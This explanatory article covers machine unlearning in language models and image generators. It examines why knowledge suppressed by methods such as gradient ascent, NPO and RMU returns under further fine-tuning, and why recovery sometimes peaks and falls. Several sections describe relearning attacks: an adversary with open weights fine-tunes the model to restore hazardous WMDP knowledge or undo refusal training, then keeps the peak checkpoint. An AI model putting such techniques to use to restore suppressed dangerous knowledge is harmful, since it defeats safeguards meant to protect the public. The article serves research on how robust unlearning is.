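# Why recovery of suppressed knowledge can peak and then fall during fine-tuning

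## What does it mean for suppressed knowledge to return?

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove some of that knowledge after training, for example because someone has asked for their data to be deleted, a text is under copyright, or the knowledge is dangerous. Many unlearned models stop giving the unwanted answers but give them again after a little more training, sometimes on text that does not contain those answers. In some experiments this recovery grows as long as training continues, while in others it peaks and then falls.

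The example here is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, a fictitious writer from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them in its earlier training, and researchers know exactly which data a model learned their names from. One question gives a place and date of birth (Kuwait City, 1956) and asks for the author's full name.

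### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It proceeds in steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability. It then works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

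w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is the set of weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. Most of the experiments below use AdamW, a refinement that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular step so that researchers can test the model as it was then.

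To teach models about the 200 authors, Maini and colleagues trained for five epochs on 4,000 question-answer pairs in batches of 32, or 125 steps per epoch and 625 in total. This raised the ROUGE score of Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE measures how much of the true answer's wording appears in the model's answer. The model scored 0.36 before this training because its answers could match some of that wording without containing the correct fact.

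### Unlearning and four of its methods

Unlearning starts from a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and usually a retain set, the data on which the model should still perform well. In the most common version of the Al-Kuwaiti example, the forget set holds the 200 question-answer pairs about him and nine other authors, and the retain set holds the 3,800 pairs about the remaining 190. Developers judge success against a retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set. Making one for TOFU takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the original Llama model on the 190 authors. Retraining a model that learned from a large part of the internet is usually too expensive, so developers alter the existing weights and hope to get a similar model.

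Gradient ascent is the simplest way to do this. It reverses the training update on the forget set, which raises the loss on Al-Kuwaiti's answers. The loss has no upper limit, so the weights can keep moving long after the answer is gone. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that with gradient ascent, the model's general performance soon collapsed and its output turned to gibberish.

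Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gradient ascent with each example's gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The factor starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so an example has little further effect on the weights once the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

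Representation misdirection (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained the model so that text from the forget set produces enlarged activations in one fixed random direction, which later layers cannot use, while activations on harmless text stay close to their old values. They changed only three layers, and wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

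Circuit breaking is a closely related method. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model's internal representations of harmful output to be at right angles to the original ones, again using a retain set to preserve its other representations. They aimed to prevent a kind of behaviour, whatever the prompt, rather than to target a particular body of training data.

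Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for methods that aim to match the reference model retrained without the data. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and RMU and circuit breaking as obfuscation of representations. The usual tests do not distinguish these from removal, because they check only whether the model fails to produce the right answer. A model that refuses every question passes such a test, even though a model that never saw the data would still make plausible guesses.

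### Suppression and removal

Suppose the unlearned model no longer gives Al-Kuwaiti's name. Either its weights no longer link that birthplace to that name, or they still do and something prevents the name from reaching the output. The two cases can look identical from the answers alone.

Further fine-tuning can distinguish them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) first made the model unlearn the ten authors, then fine-tuned it on questions that ask for the full names of other authors, such as one born in Taipei whose name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. This second dataset, called the relearn set, does not contain the target facts, which are the facts used to measure recovery (here, the suppressed authors' names). The suppressed names still returned completely after unlearning with SCRUB. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, a small number of fine-tuning updates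 was enough to bring names back.

As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a retrained reference model and tested it at five points up to step 47. It never produced a target name. The relearn set therefore cannot have taught the names, and the unlearned model must still have had them in its weights. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who named benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also insisted that the new data must be insufficient to supply the answer, because otherwise the experiment shows ordinary learning. In one of their examples, a model trained by gradient ascent gave the title of one of Al-Kuwaiti's books as "Tensor Law" instead of *Le Petit Sultan*. Fine-tuning on questions that mention only another of his books restored the correct title.

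Some studies skip the control. For example, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) fine-tunes models on paragraphs about an erased concept, leaves out direct answers to the test questions, and treats any gain in accuracy as a sign that the information was suppressed. That inference is safe only if a model without the knowledge would gain nothing from the same paragraphs, which is not always true. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) adapts the experiment to knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities and the relations between them, and finds that the retrained reference also recovers some of the missing facts. Facts in a graph constrain one another, so fine-tuning on some of them can make others guessable. In such cases, only recovery beyond that of the reference indicates suppression.

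Other evidence does not depend on fine-tuning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examines 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by finding the internal features that belong to a forgotten class and turning them back up while the model runs. For most of the methods, the model could recognise the class again, even though its weights had not changed since the unlearning.

Even complete removal does not guarantee that an output can never appear. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model retrained without any picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because models generalise from the data they were trained on. The retrained reference is therefore a standard only for the influence of particular data.

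### Three kinds of relearn set

The data used for fine-tuning after unlearning (the relearn set) can relate to the target facts in different ways, so experiments with different relearn sets measure different things.

The relearn set may contain the target facts. If it includes the question and answer about Al-Kuwaiti, even the retrained reference will eventually learn his name, so the name's return is weak evidence that the unlearned model had retained it, and only the speed of the return is informative. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret string came back within one to three steps of direct training, whichever part of the model the unlearning had edited, and concludes that no edit had removed it. The step count alone would not prove this, since a model may quickly learn a short string it has never seen. But a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations,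 could still read the secret from the edited model without error.

A second kind contains related facts without the targets. These can be questions with the same form as the target question, such as those asking for other authors' names, or questions about the same subject, such as Al-Kuwaiti's genre or birthplace, which also include his name. Yoon and colleagues tested both after 50 steps of gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on the names of other authors quickly recovered suppressed knowledge, but fine-tuning on questions about the suppressed authors recovered none, however long it lasted.

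Fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as gibberish, filler or articles on another subject, can also restore suppressed knowledge, though often less effectively than related text. Hu and colleagues tested this in a small artificial experiment with a model that had memorised, then unlearned, lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". Fine-tuning on English name lists that stopped at "Anthony" restored the pair in every test. Lists of women's names restored it in 20 per cent of tests and gibberish in 9 per cent, compared with none without fine-tuning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used equal amounts of relearning data and also found that the forget set restored performance faster than retained or unrelated data. More closely related text does not always work better, though. When Yoon and colleagues tested a model that had unlearned Harry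 Potter trivia, fine-tuning on Lorem ipsum, the printers' dummy text, worked about as well as fine-tuning on passages about Harry.

The shape of the recovery may depend on this distinction. When the relearn set contains the target facts, the loss includes them, so training raises their score and then keeps it high. If the set leaves them out, their score may still rise as a side effect of learning something else, but nothing in the training objective prevents a later side effect from lowering it. This is an expectation based on the update rule, and the experiments have not yet tested it by comparing whole curves across all three kinds of data.

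### The recovery curve

Let R(t) be the score on the target facts after t steps of fine-tuning on the relearn set. In the Al-Kuwaiti example it is the share of target questions to which the model's answer contains the author's exact full name. R(0) is the score of the unlearned model before any fine-tuning, and the recovery curve is R(t) plotted against t. For a run of N steps, two numbers summarise the curve:

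- Endpoint recovery, R(N), is the score at the last step.
- Peak recovery, P(N), is the highest score at any step up to N, that is, P(N) = max R(t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ N.

In a hypothetical run, a model gives none of ten names at the start, six after 20 steps and three when the run ends at step 47. Six is its highest score. Endpoint recovery is 30 per cent and peak recovery is 60 per cent. If the run had stopped at step 20, both would have been 60 per cent.

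Peak recovery, P(N), can never fall as N grows, because it is the maximum score up to step N, and P(N+1) is the larger of P(N) and R(N+1). Endpoint recovery, R(N), can fall. A study that reports only peak recovery therefore cannot show a decline, however long its runs. A low endpoint score could mean either that the knowledge hardly came back or that it came back and then disappeared again.

Some papers measure recovery at a fixed point in fine-tuning, while others look for its peak across steps. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* measures accuracy after two epochs, by which time the curve had levelled off for the two methods it plots. In their tests on existing benchmarks, Yoon and colleagues scored the model at every step and reported the best result. *When Forgotten Facts Return* says the general practice is to take the worst point across steps and learning rates, because recovery grows as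 fine-tuning proceeds. However, Hu and colleagues saw success on TOFU drop in runs of more than 40 steps.

The unit on the horizontal axis also affects comparisons between runs. One epoch on a large relearn set contains more steps than one epoch on a small set, so after one epoch each, the model trained on the larger set has had more training. Even the same number of steps can represent different amounts of training if the learning rates differ. In their TOFU experiments, Yoon and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 when they trained only a small set of added weights (a technique known as LoRA) and 0.000002 when they trained the whole model, a fiftyfold difference.

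### Models with public weights

This matters most in practice for models that anyone can download. Hu and colleagues distinguish an adversary who holds the weights from one who can only fine-tune through a company's paid service. The service can inspect the data customers send, but Yoon and colleagues warn that a filter for forbidden topics would let through harmless questions that share only their form with the suppressed ones. If the customer gets back only the finished model, endpoint recovery is the relevant measure.

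Someone who has the weights works under no such supervision. They choose the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and they can keep every checkpoint. If recovery peaks at step 20 and has faded by step 47, they can still use the checkpoint from step 20, so a claim of tamper resistance based on R(47) would overstate the model's resistance. The developer could not correct the mistake with a new release, because copies of the old weights would remain in circulation. The decline, if it is real, would matter to someone who fine-tunes the same model for an innocent purpose and uses only the final version, because it would determine whether the model they deploy contains the suppressed knowledge.

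## When has recovery been seen to peak and then fall?

Hu and colleagues gave an early report of recovery peaking and then falling, in an experiment that restored Al-Kuwaiti's book title *Le Petit Sultan*. Other published recovery curves fluctuate, level off or keep rising, but the experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the curves differ.

### Book titles in TOFU

Hu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small open language model, on the TOFU authors and then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn the 200 question-answer pairs about ten of them. The relearn set named only one book by each author (for Al-Kuwaiti, *Promise by the Seine*), and they tested the model on the others with two prompts per author. One prompt asked for more titles, and the other began a list with the named book for the model to finish. An attempt counted as a success if the output contained the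 exact title of another book.

For a model with 30 steps of unlearning, the success rate fell from 40 per cent after 30 steps of fine-tuning to 30 per cent after 48 and 20 per cent after 60. As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors, and it scored zero at all three points.

Lightly unlearned models could recover more than 70 per cent of the titles, and heavier unlearning made recovery harder. But at every level of unlearning tested, the success rate dropped once fine-tuning went beyond 40 steps.

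These percentages are based on ten authors, so a drop from 40 to 20 per cent is a difference of two authors. The drop appeared at every level of unlearning, which makes a fluke less likely. But all the runs share one original model and the same ten authors, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments would be.

The outputs for Al-Kuwaiti show recovery rising and then falling. After 15 steps the model invented a title, "Chenabao Boyoungou", and drifted into a passage about French cooking. After 30 steps it recovered *Le Petit Sultan*. After 48 it gave "Promise by the River Algiers", which begins like the one book in the relearn set. Hu and colleagues call 30 steps a "sweet spot" and attribute the last answer to overfitting, in which the model copies its fine-tuning data too closely. Their explanation fits this answer well, but this is only one example, and the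 success rates do not include the answers that replaced the other lost titles.

Hu and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment is weaker evidence for a fall. They trained Llama-2-7B on the novels, trivia questions and fan discussions, then made it unlearn them by training it on altered text in which generic words replaced the distinctive ones. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the text of one of the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The answer to all ten test questions was Hermione Granger. One question was who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 steps of fine-tuning it answered correctly, but after 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge". Hu and colleagues describe a general drop only for TOFU, so the evidence here is a single question that the model answered correctly and then incorrectly.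 If this does reflect a fall, it began between 400 and 1,600 steps, so the 40 steps of the TOFU experiment are not a general threshold.

A third experiment in the same paper, an artificial one using lists of first names, produced only a rise. In the lists, "Mark" often followed "Anthony", and the relearn set stopped at "Anthony". When the training data had repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it in 8 per cent of tests after seven steps, 48 per cent after 12 and 100 per cent after 17. With three repetitions, the rates at the same steps were 1, 1 and 23 per cent, and with one repetition the rate stayed at zero. The strength of the original association clearly affects how fast the pair returns. But these runs ended at step 17, well before recovery began to drop in TOFU, so they provide little evidence about whether a fall would follow.

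### The BLUR ranking

If recovery can peak partway through a run, the choice of when to measure it can change which relearn set appears most effective. This happened with BLUR, a benchmark that the same four researchers published with two colleagues in 2025. BLUR tests whether text on the same subject as the suppressed knowledge restores more of it than other text does. It covers three bodies of knowledge and provides three relearn sets for each:

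| Suppressed knowledge | Closely related | Loosely related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security | Background passages on the topics of 15 questions | General biology | Lorem ipsum |
| Harry Potter trivia | Descriptions of Harry | Wizards and magic | Lorem ipsum |
| RWKU, facts about 200 famous people | Films and celebrities | Car brands | Lorem ipsum |

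The BLUR paper reported that recovery followed the order of the columns, with the most closely related text restoring the most knowledge. Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments and found two problems with this conclusion.

The first was the amount of training. BLUR measured recovery after one epoch, but its relearn sets differ in size, so the larger ones had the advantage of more updates. At a batch size of 16, for example, a hypothetical set of 144 passages would give nine updates in an epoch, while a set of 32 would give two.

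On WMDP, after unlearning with NPO, an epoch had the same number of steps for the closely related passages as for the general biology passages. Recovery with the biology passages overtook recovery with the related ones after the second step. Recovery rose and fell during these runs and could be highest in the middle, so even with equal steps, a ranking based on the last step depended partly on where the epoch ended.

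To correct for both problems, Yoon and colleagues gave all three relearn sets the same number of steps (nine for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and four for the famous people). They scored the model after every step and kept the best score. Most of the difference between the sets disappeared, though the ranking did not reverse. In many cases the loosely related text led to nearly as much recovery as the closely related text, and for Harry Potter so did Lorem ipsum. They concluded that a shared subject was not the main cause of recovery, and argued that shared sentence form was.

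These runs are weaker evidence of a peak followed by a fall than the TOFU result. The WMDP score is an average over 1,210 questions, so a few lucky answers cannot explain its changes. But it measures how much wording the model's answers share with those it gave before unlearning, and that overlap can change even if the facts in the answers do not. Nine steps are also too few to distinguish a lasting decline from a brief dip. The summary results give only peak recovery, so they cannot show whether recovery later fell.

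### Authors' names in TOFU

Yoon and colleagues also tracked recovery over longer runs in the experiment that used questions about other authors' names to restore the names of the ten suppressed authors. They scored each answer on whether it contained the exact name, how similar it was in meaning to the original model's answer, and whether GPT-4o judged the name fully recovered.

| Fine-tuning steps | Exact name | Similarity in meaning | GPT-4o judge |
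|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 23 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 47 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

The exact-name score peaks at step 23 and then drops by 0.1, or one name in ten. The judge's score peaks at step 35, and the similarity score is highest at the end. Together, the scores look more like a steep rise followed by a plateau than a fall, and anyone who saw only the first column could easily overinterpret the drop.

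When they repeated the experiment with Phi-1.5, the model Hu and colleagues had used, it kept regaining more of the names through the last fine-tuning step, step 47, after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. This is the closest to a direct counterexample, because the model and benchmark are the same and the relearn set again leaves out the target facts.

Hu and colleagues also used smaller batches than Yoon and colleagues (eight examples rather than 16) and a higher learning rate (0.0002 rather than 0.0001). The model in Hu and colleagues' book-title experiment had processed 320 examples by step 40, while the model in Yoon and colleagues' name experiment had processed 752 by step 47 with no reported drop. The number of examples alone therefore cannot explain the fall. The learning rate might, and so might the relearn set. The relearn set in the book-title experiment repeated a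 wrong answer to the test question (the permitted book), while the one in the name experiment contained only the names of unrelated people.

Yoon and colleagues also tested models that had learned to refuse questions about the ten authors or to say they did not know the answer. Such training is closer to ordinary safety training than to unlearning. The refusals were quicker to train, but fine-tuning on other authors' names undid them almost completely within a few steps, faster than it undid gradient ascent or NPO. The facts were invented and harmless, so the result is only indirect evidence of how refusals of dangerous requests would behave.

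### Fine-tuning on the suppressed facts themselves

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tracked recovery over ten epochs of fine-tuning. They first made Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights, unlearn a tenth of TOFU. They then fine-tuned it on the forget and retain sets together, so the relearn set contained every target fact.

Their measure is extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word. If an answer has |y| tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and the model needs the first k of them, then

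extraction strength = 1 − k/|y|

A model that needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Chen and colleagues compared RMU and NPO with a pruning method of their own, which sets to zero the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They also included a retrained reference. The scores after different numbers of epochs were:

| Model | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
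|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.649 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| Pruning | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| Retrained reference | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.365 |

Every score rises at every measurement. The long training did not damage the RMU model, whose utility was 0.581 at the start and 0.587 after ten epochs. Ten epochs over TOFU's 4,000 pairs would be about 1,250 steps at a batch size of 32, the size Chen and colleagues give for one of their other runs. That would be about 20 times as many steps as the longest run in the book-title experiment.

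The reference model in the last row of the table rises to 0.365 through ordinary learning, so some of the rise in the other rows must also be ordinary learning. Subtracting the reference's score from the unlearned model's roughly corrects for this. For RMU, the difference is 0.393 after one epoch, 0.810 after five and 0.634 after ten. It peaks and then falls, even though the RMU model's own score never falls, because that model has almost nothing left to recover while the reference is still learning. For NPO, which is further from the maximum score, the difference is still growing at the end, from 0.069 after one epoch to 0.455 after ten. Recovery measured relative to a reference could therefore peak and fall without the model having lost anything.

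Chen and colleagues varied the number of epochs only for this combined relearn set. When they fine-tuned on the retain set alone, they did so for one epoch. One RMU model barely changed, from 0.035 to 0.039, while another rose from 0.056 to 0.291. Extending those runs to ten epochs, with everything else the same, would be a good test of whether recovery eventually falls when the target facts are absent.

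### Erased concepts in image generators

Image-generating models can also recover what developers have removed. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in small steps guided by a text prompt. They used seven methods to erase concepts such as objects or celebrities from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, and then fine-tuned it on images of other things. They call the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence".

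In one task they erased automobiles, ships and birds, and then fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on images of unrelated things such as trout, bees and roses. A separate model judged whether the generator's output contained the erased objects. For three of the methods, the share of images that did was:

| Method | How it erases a concept | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt | 0.192 | 0.990 |
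| MACE | Combines a direct edit of the weights with further training | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| UCE | Edits the weights directly, without training | 0.023 | 0.030 |

The ESD results show that fine-tuning on unrelated images can restore an erased object. The MACE scores are low, but they were measured only once before fine-tuning and once after, so the object could have returned partway through and then faded again.

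Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the length of fine-tuning in one case. They used MACE to erase ten celebrities, then trained on 250 images of other people. After only 20 steps, a face classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 12 per cent of the generated portraits, and the rate rose with more steps. With a smaller relearn set of 50 images, the rate still reached 16 per cent after 1,000 steps. This is one method and one task, but it shows that leaving the targets out of the relearn set is not enough to produce a fall.

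### Scores that cannot show a fall

Many relearning studies train for long enough that a peak could appear, but report only one number per run. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) runs relearning for ten epochs on data that does not overlap with the test questions. It reports the result from the epoch with the most recovery, because an attacker would stop there. For Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP biology questions, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.017 after unlearning with the paper's method and at most 0.033 during relearning. That maximum would be the same whether recovery peaked in the second epoch and then fell or kept rising until the tenth.

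In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also give a single score after relearning. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. With RMU, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on computer-security questions from 28.7 to 54.6 per cent, close to the original model's 57.6 per cent.

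Their paper is of interest here mainly for its theory, which predicts a curve that only rises. Xiao and colleagues divide the model's activations into separate directions and estimate how much of the change made by unlearning is reversed along each one after T steps of fine-tuning:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and c is a positive constant. Directions with larger variance recover faster, but the formula's value rises toward 1 as T grows and never falls. The drop in the book-title experiment does not directly contradict the formula, because the derivation treats the model as approximately linear and describes activations rather than answers. But the drop does suggest that a fall must come from something the formula leaves out.

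### Comparing the curves

The following table brings together the experiments that measured recovery at more than one point during fine-tuning.

| Setting | Relearn set | Length of run | Shape of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU book titles, Phi-1.5 (Hu and colleagues) | One permitted book per author, targets absent | 60 steps | Rises, then falls after about 40 steps |
| Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B (Hu and colleagues) | Text from one of the novels, target name absent | 1,600 steps | One question answered correctly at 400 steps and wrongly at 1,600 |
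| Pairs of first names, Llama-2-7B (Hu and colleagues) | Lists that stop before the target name | 17 steps | Rises throughout when the pair was repeated often |
| WMDP after NPO, Zephyr-7B (Yoon and colleagues) | Related passages, general biology or Lorem ipsum | 9 steps | Fluctuates, sometimes with a peak mid-run |
| TOFU authors' names, main experiment (Yoon and colleagues) | Other authors' names, targets absent | 47 steps | Rises steeply, then levels off |
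| TOFU authors' names, Phi-1.5 (Yoon and colleagues) | Other authors' names, targets absent | 47 steps | Rises |
| TOFU answers, Llama-3.2-1B (Chen and colleagues) | Forget set and retain set, targets present | 10 epochs | Rises throughout |
| Erased celebrities, Stable Diffusion with MACE (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | Images of other celebrities, targets absent | From 20 steps upwards | Rises with more steps |

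All the falls and mid-run peaks occurred with relearn sets that were not meant to contain the target facts, while the one experiment that included the targets showed only a rise. This would be expected if training on the targets keeps their score high and training on other data does not. But the comparison relies on that single experiment with the targets, and only the book-title experiment shows a clear fall across several runs. Three of the experiments without the targets also showed a continuing rise, though two of these used runs of fewer than 50 steps, which may have been too short for a fall to appear.

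The book-title result may not apply to other kinds of knowledge, because the model had learned those titles through fine-tuning shortly before it unlearned them. Sondej and colleagues avoid TOFU because tests on recently inserted facts may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from a model's original training. This difference could also affect how long a recovered fact lasts. The nine-step WMDP run is the only curve in the table that shows a peak for a language model's original knowledge.

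## Is the fall real forgetting or a flaw in the measurement?

A recovery curve can fall even if the model has not lost the recovered facts. In the hypothetical run described earlier, a model gave six of ten suppressed names after 20 steps of fine-tuning and only three after 47. Later updates may have overwritten the three missing names while leaving the rest of the model intact, or they may have damaged the whole model, so that it does worse at everything. The model may instead still store the names but have learned the answer style of the relearn set, so that the test no longer elicits them. Or the model may hardly have changed, and the score may have fallen by chance.

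These explanations predict different results in three further measurements: utility, a test of the same facts with reworded questions, and a repeat of the run with a new seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples).

| Explanation | Utility | Same facts, other question formats | New seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts overwritten | Holds | Scores fall too | Scores fall again |
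| Whole model damaged | Falls | Scores fall too | Scores fall again |
| Answer style adopted | Holds, unless its test rewards the old style | Some scores hold | Scores fall again |
| Noise | Holds | Scores move in no common direction | No consistent fall |

More than one explanation can apply to the same run. For instance, a high learning rate could overwrite the target facts and also harm the model's other knowledge and abilities.

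### Damage to the whole model

Chen and colleagues measured how the learning rate affects recovery and utility. They used the models and relearn set from their ten-epoch experiment, but trained for one epoch in every run and varied only the learning rate. In the table, recovery is extraction strength, and utility combines nine measures of what the model should have kept.

| Learning rate | RMU recovery | RMU utility | Reference recovery | Reference utility |
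|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.035 | 0.581 | 0.060 | 0.593 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.584 | 0.062 | 0.590 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.068 | 0.588 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.592 | 0.103 | 0.582 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.550 | 0.135 | 0.541 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.445 | 0.109 | 0.446 |

The peak in the RMU column is across learning rates, not across training steps. Each row gives the final result of a separate run of the same length, so the table does not show any model recovering facts and then losing them. When Chen and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.00001 and trained for longer, recovery only rose.

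At the highest learning rate, damage to the model best explains the fall. Utility drops to about 0.445 in both the RMU model and the retrained reference, which had no suppressed facts to lose. The relearn set also contained every target fact, so training at this rate failed to teach the model even the answers in its training data.

The step from 0.00002 to 0.00005 is harder to interpret, because recovery falls by 41 per cent and utility by only 7 per cent. Extraction strength may be the more fragile measure, since it requires exact wording. Alternatively, the target facts may be easier to overwrite than the rest of the model's knowledge. Applying the same fine-tuning to the original model from before unlearning would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison does not include this test.

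Utility also helps explain recovery scores that stay low throughout fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues repeated the run at the highest learning rate with other optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. With plain gradient descent, the RMU model scored 0.035 for recovery and 0.574 to 0.581 for utility, because fine-tuning had hardly changed it. With Adafactor, it scored 0.088 for recovery and 0.274 for utility, because fine-tuning had badly damaged it. With Adagrad, it scored 0.597 for recovery and 0.590 for utility, so the facts could still be recovered at the same nominal learning rate that gave low recovery with AdamW.

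A damaged model may also still contain the facts. In another of their tests, gradient ascent left the model with a utility of zero and an extraction strength of 0.033. One epoch of fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised utility to 0.596 and extraction strength to 0.392, while the reference stayed at 0.059. The model had looked destroyed, but its weights still held much of the suppressed knowledge. If fine-tuning damages a model late in a run, the facts may survive in the same way.

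Damage can also make a model look resistant to relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a check based on gradients instead of answers. For each weight w_i, they average the squared gradient of the loss L over a set of texts C:

F_i(C) = average over texts x in C of (∂L(x)/∂w_i)²

A large value means a small change in that weight would strongly affect the model's predictions on those texts. Ataee and Triantafillou compute these values before and after unlearning and report the size of the change as a percentage of the original. They do this for the forget set, related material the model should keep, and unrelated Wikipedia text. A large change on the Wikipedia text suggests the unlearning has disturbed the whole model.

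They then fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget set. The RMU version had changed by only 0.24 per cent on Wikipedia text. Its accuracy on hazardous-biology questions rose from 32.9 to 69.4 per cent, close to the original model's 69.8, and its general accuracy stayed at about 65 per cent. The gradient-ascent version had changed by 15.26 per cent. It scored 24.7 per cent on the biology questions both before and after the fine-tuning, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. This unchanged score does not show that the model resisted relearning, because its general accuracy had already dropped from 65.7 to 26.8 per cent.

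The gradient measure is not reliable enough to use alone. Ataee and Triantafillou also classed gradient ascent as "globally destructive" on another model, Zephyr-7B, yet relearning raised accuracy on the suppressed material by 16.5 percentage points. In all these cases, unlearning caused the damage. To show that fine-tuning causes damage partway through a recovery curve, a study would need to measure utility at several checkpoints, including the peak and the last step.

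### Answer style

Late in Hu and colleagues' book-title experiment, the model's answer changed from *Le Petit Sultan* to "Promise by the River Algiers", an imitation of the relearn set. This is the best hint that style matters. The model may have lost the correct title by then, or it may still have linked that title to the author but started its answer with a different word. Language models write one token at a time, so if fine-tuning has made "Promise" the most likely first word, the answer cannot become *Le Petit Sultan*. A multiple-choice question that offers both titles would help to distinguish the two cases, as would tracking the probability that the model gives to *Le Petit Sultan* at each checkpoint, whatever it writes.

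The format of a test can greatly change the result even when the weights stay the same. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for a string of tokens that brings back suppressed answers when placed before a question. The string restored nearly all of the original accuracy when the test compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but helped little when it used the text of the answers. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) likewise reports that, in experiments with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the effect of existing unlearning methods depends strongly on the form of the question.

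The format of the relearn set also matters. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) divided a forget set into parts and made the model unlearn them in stages, so that later training on one part would restore less of the others. They tested this by fine-tuning the model on some parts and asking multiple-choice questions about the rest. The relearn set was either multiple-choice questions or raw text about the same material. The table gives the percentage accuracy on part A after fine-tuning on part B.

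| Suppressed knowledge | Unlearning method | Multiple-choice relearn set | Raw-text relearn set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | RMU | 41 | 48 |
| WMDP | Layered RMU | 31 | 44 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | RMU | 52 | 65 |
| MMLU | Layered RMU | 30 | 54 |
| Years (dates of historical events) | RMU | 56 | 59 |
| Years | Layered RMU | 40 | 33 |

Raw text usually restored more than the multiple-choice relearn set, even though the test was multiple-choice. For layered RMU on MMLU, the gap is 24 points, so someone who had tried only the multiple-choice set would have concluded that the model retained much less than it did. The reversal in the last row suggests that no single format is always the better test.

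Qian and colleagues varied the format of the training data, not of the test, and reported only the best epoch of each run, so these figures do not show that a change of style can make recovery fall. They do show that a score in a single format is a poor guide to how much the model still stores.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate recovery by counting correct answers that don't reflect recovered knowledge. In a small forum study, a researcher removed one direction from the activations of two Llama-3-8B models unlearned with versions of RMU. Many of their answers to hazardous-biology questions then changed from wrong to right. But when the models wrote out their answers, the researcher judged that the reasoning supported the correct choice in only 40 per cent of the sampled cases for one model and 47 per cent for the other. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the choice, made no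 sense or gave it no support.

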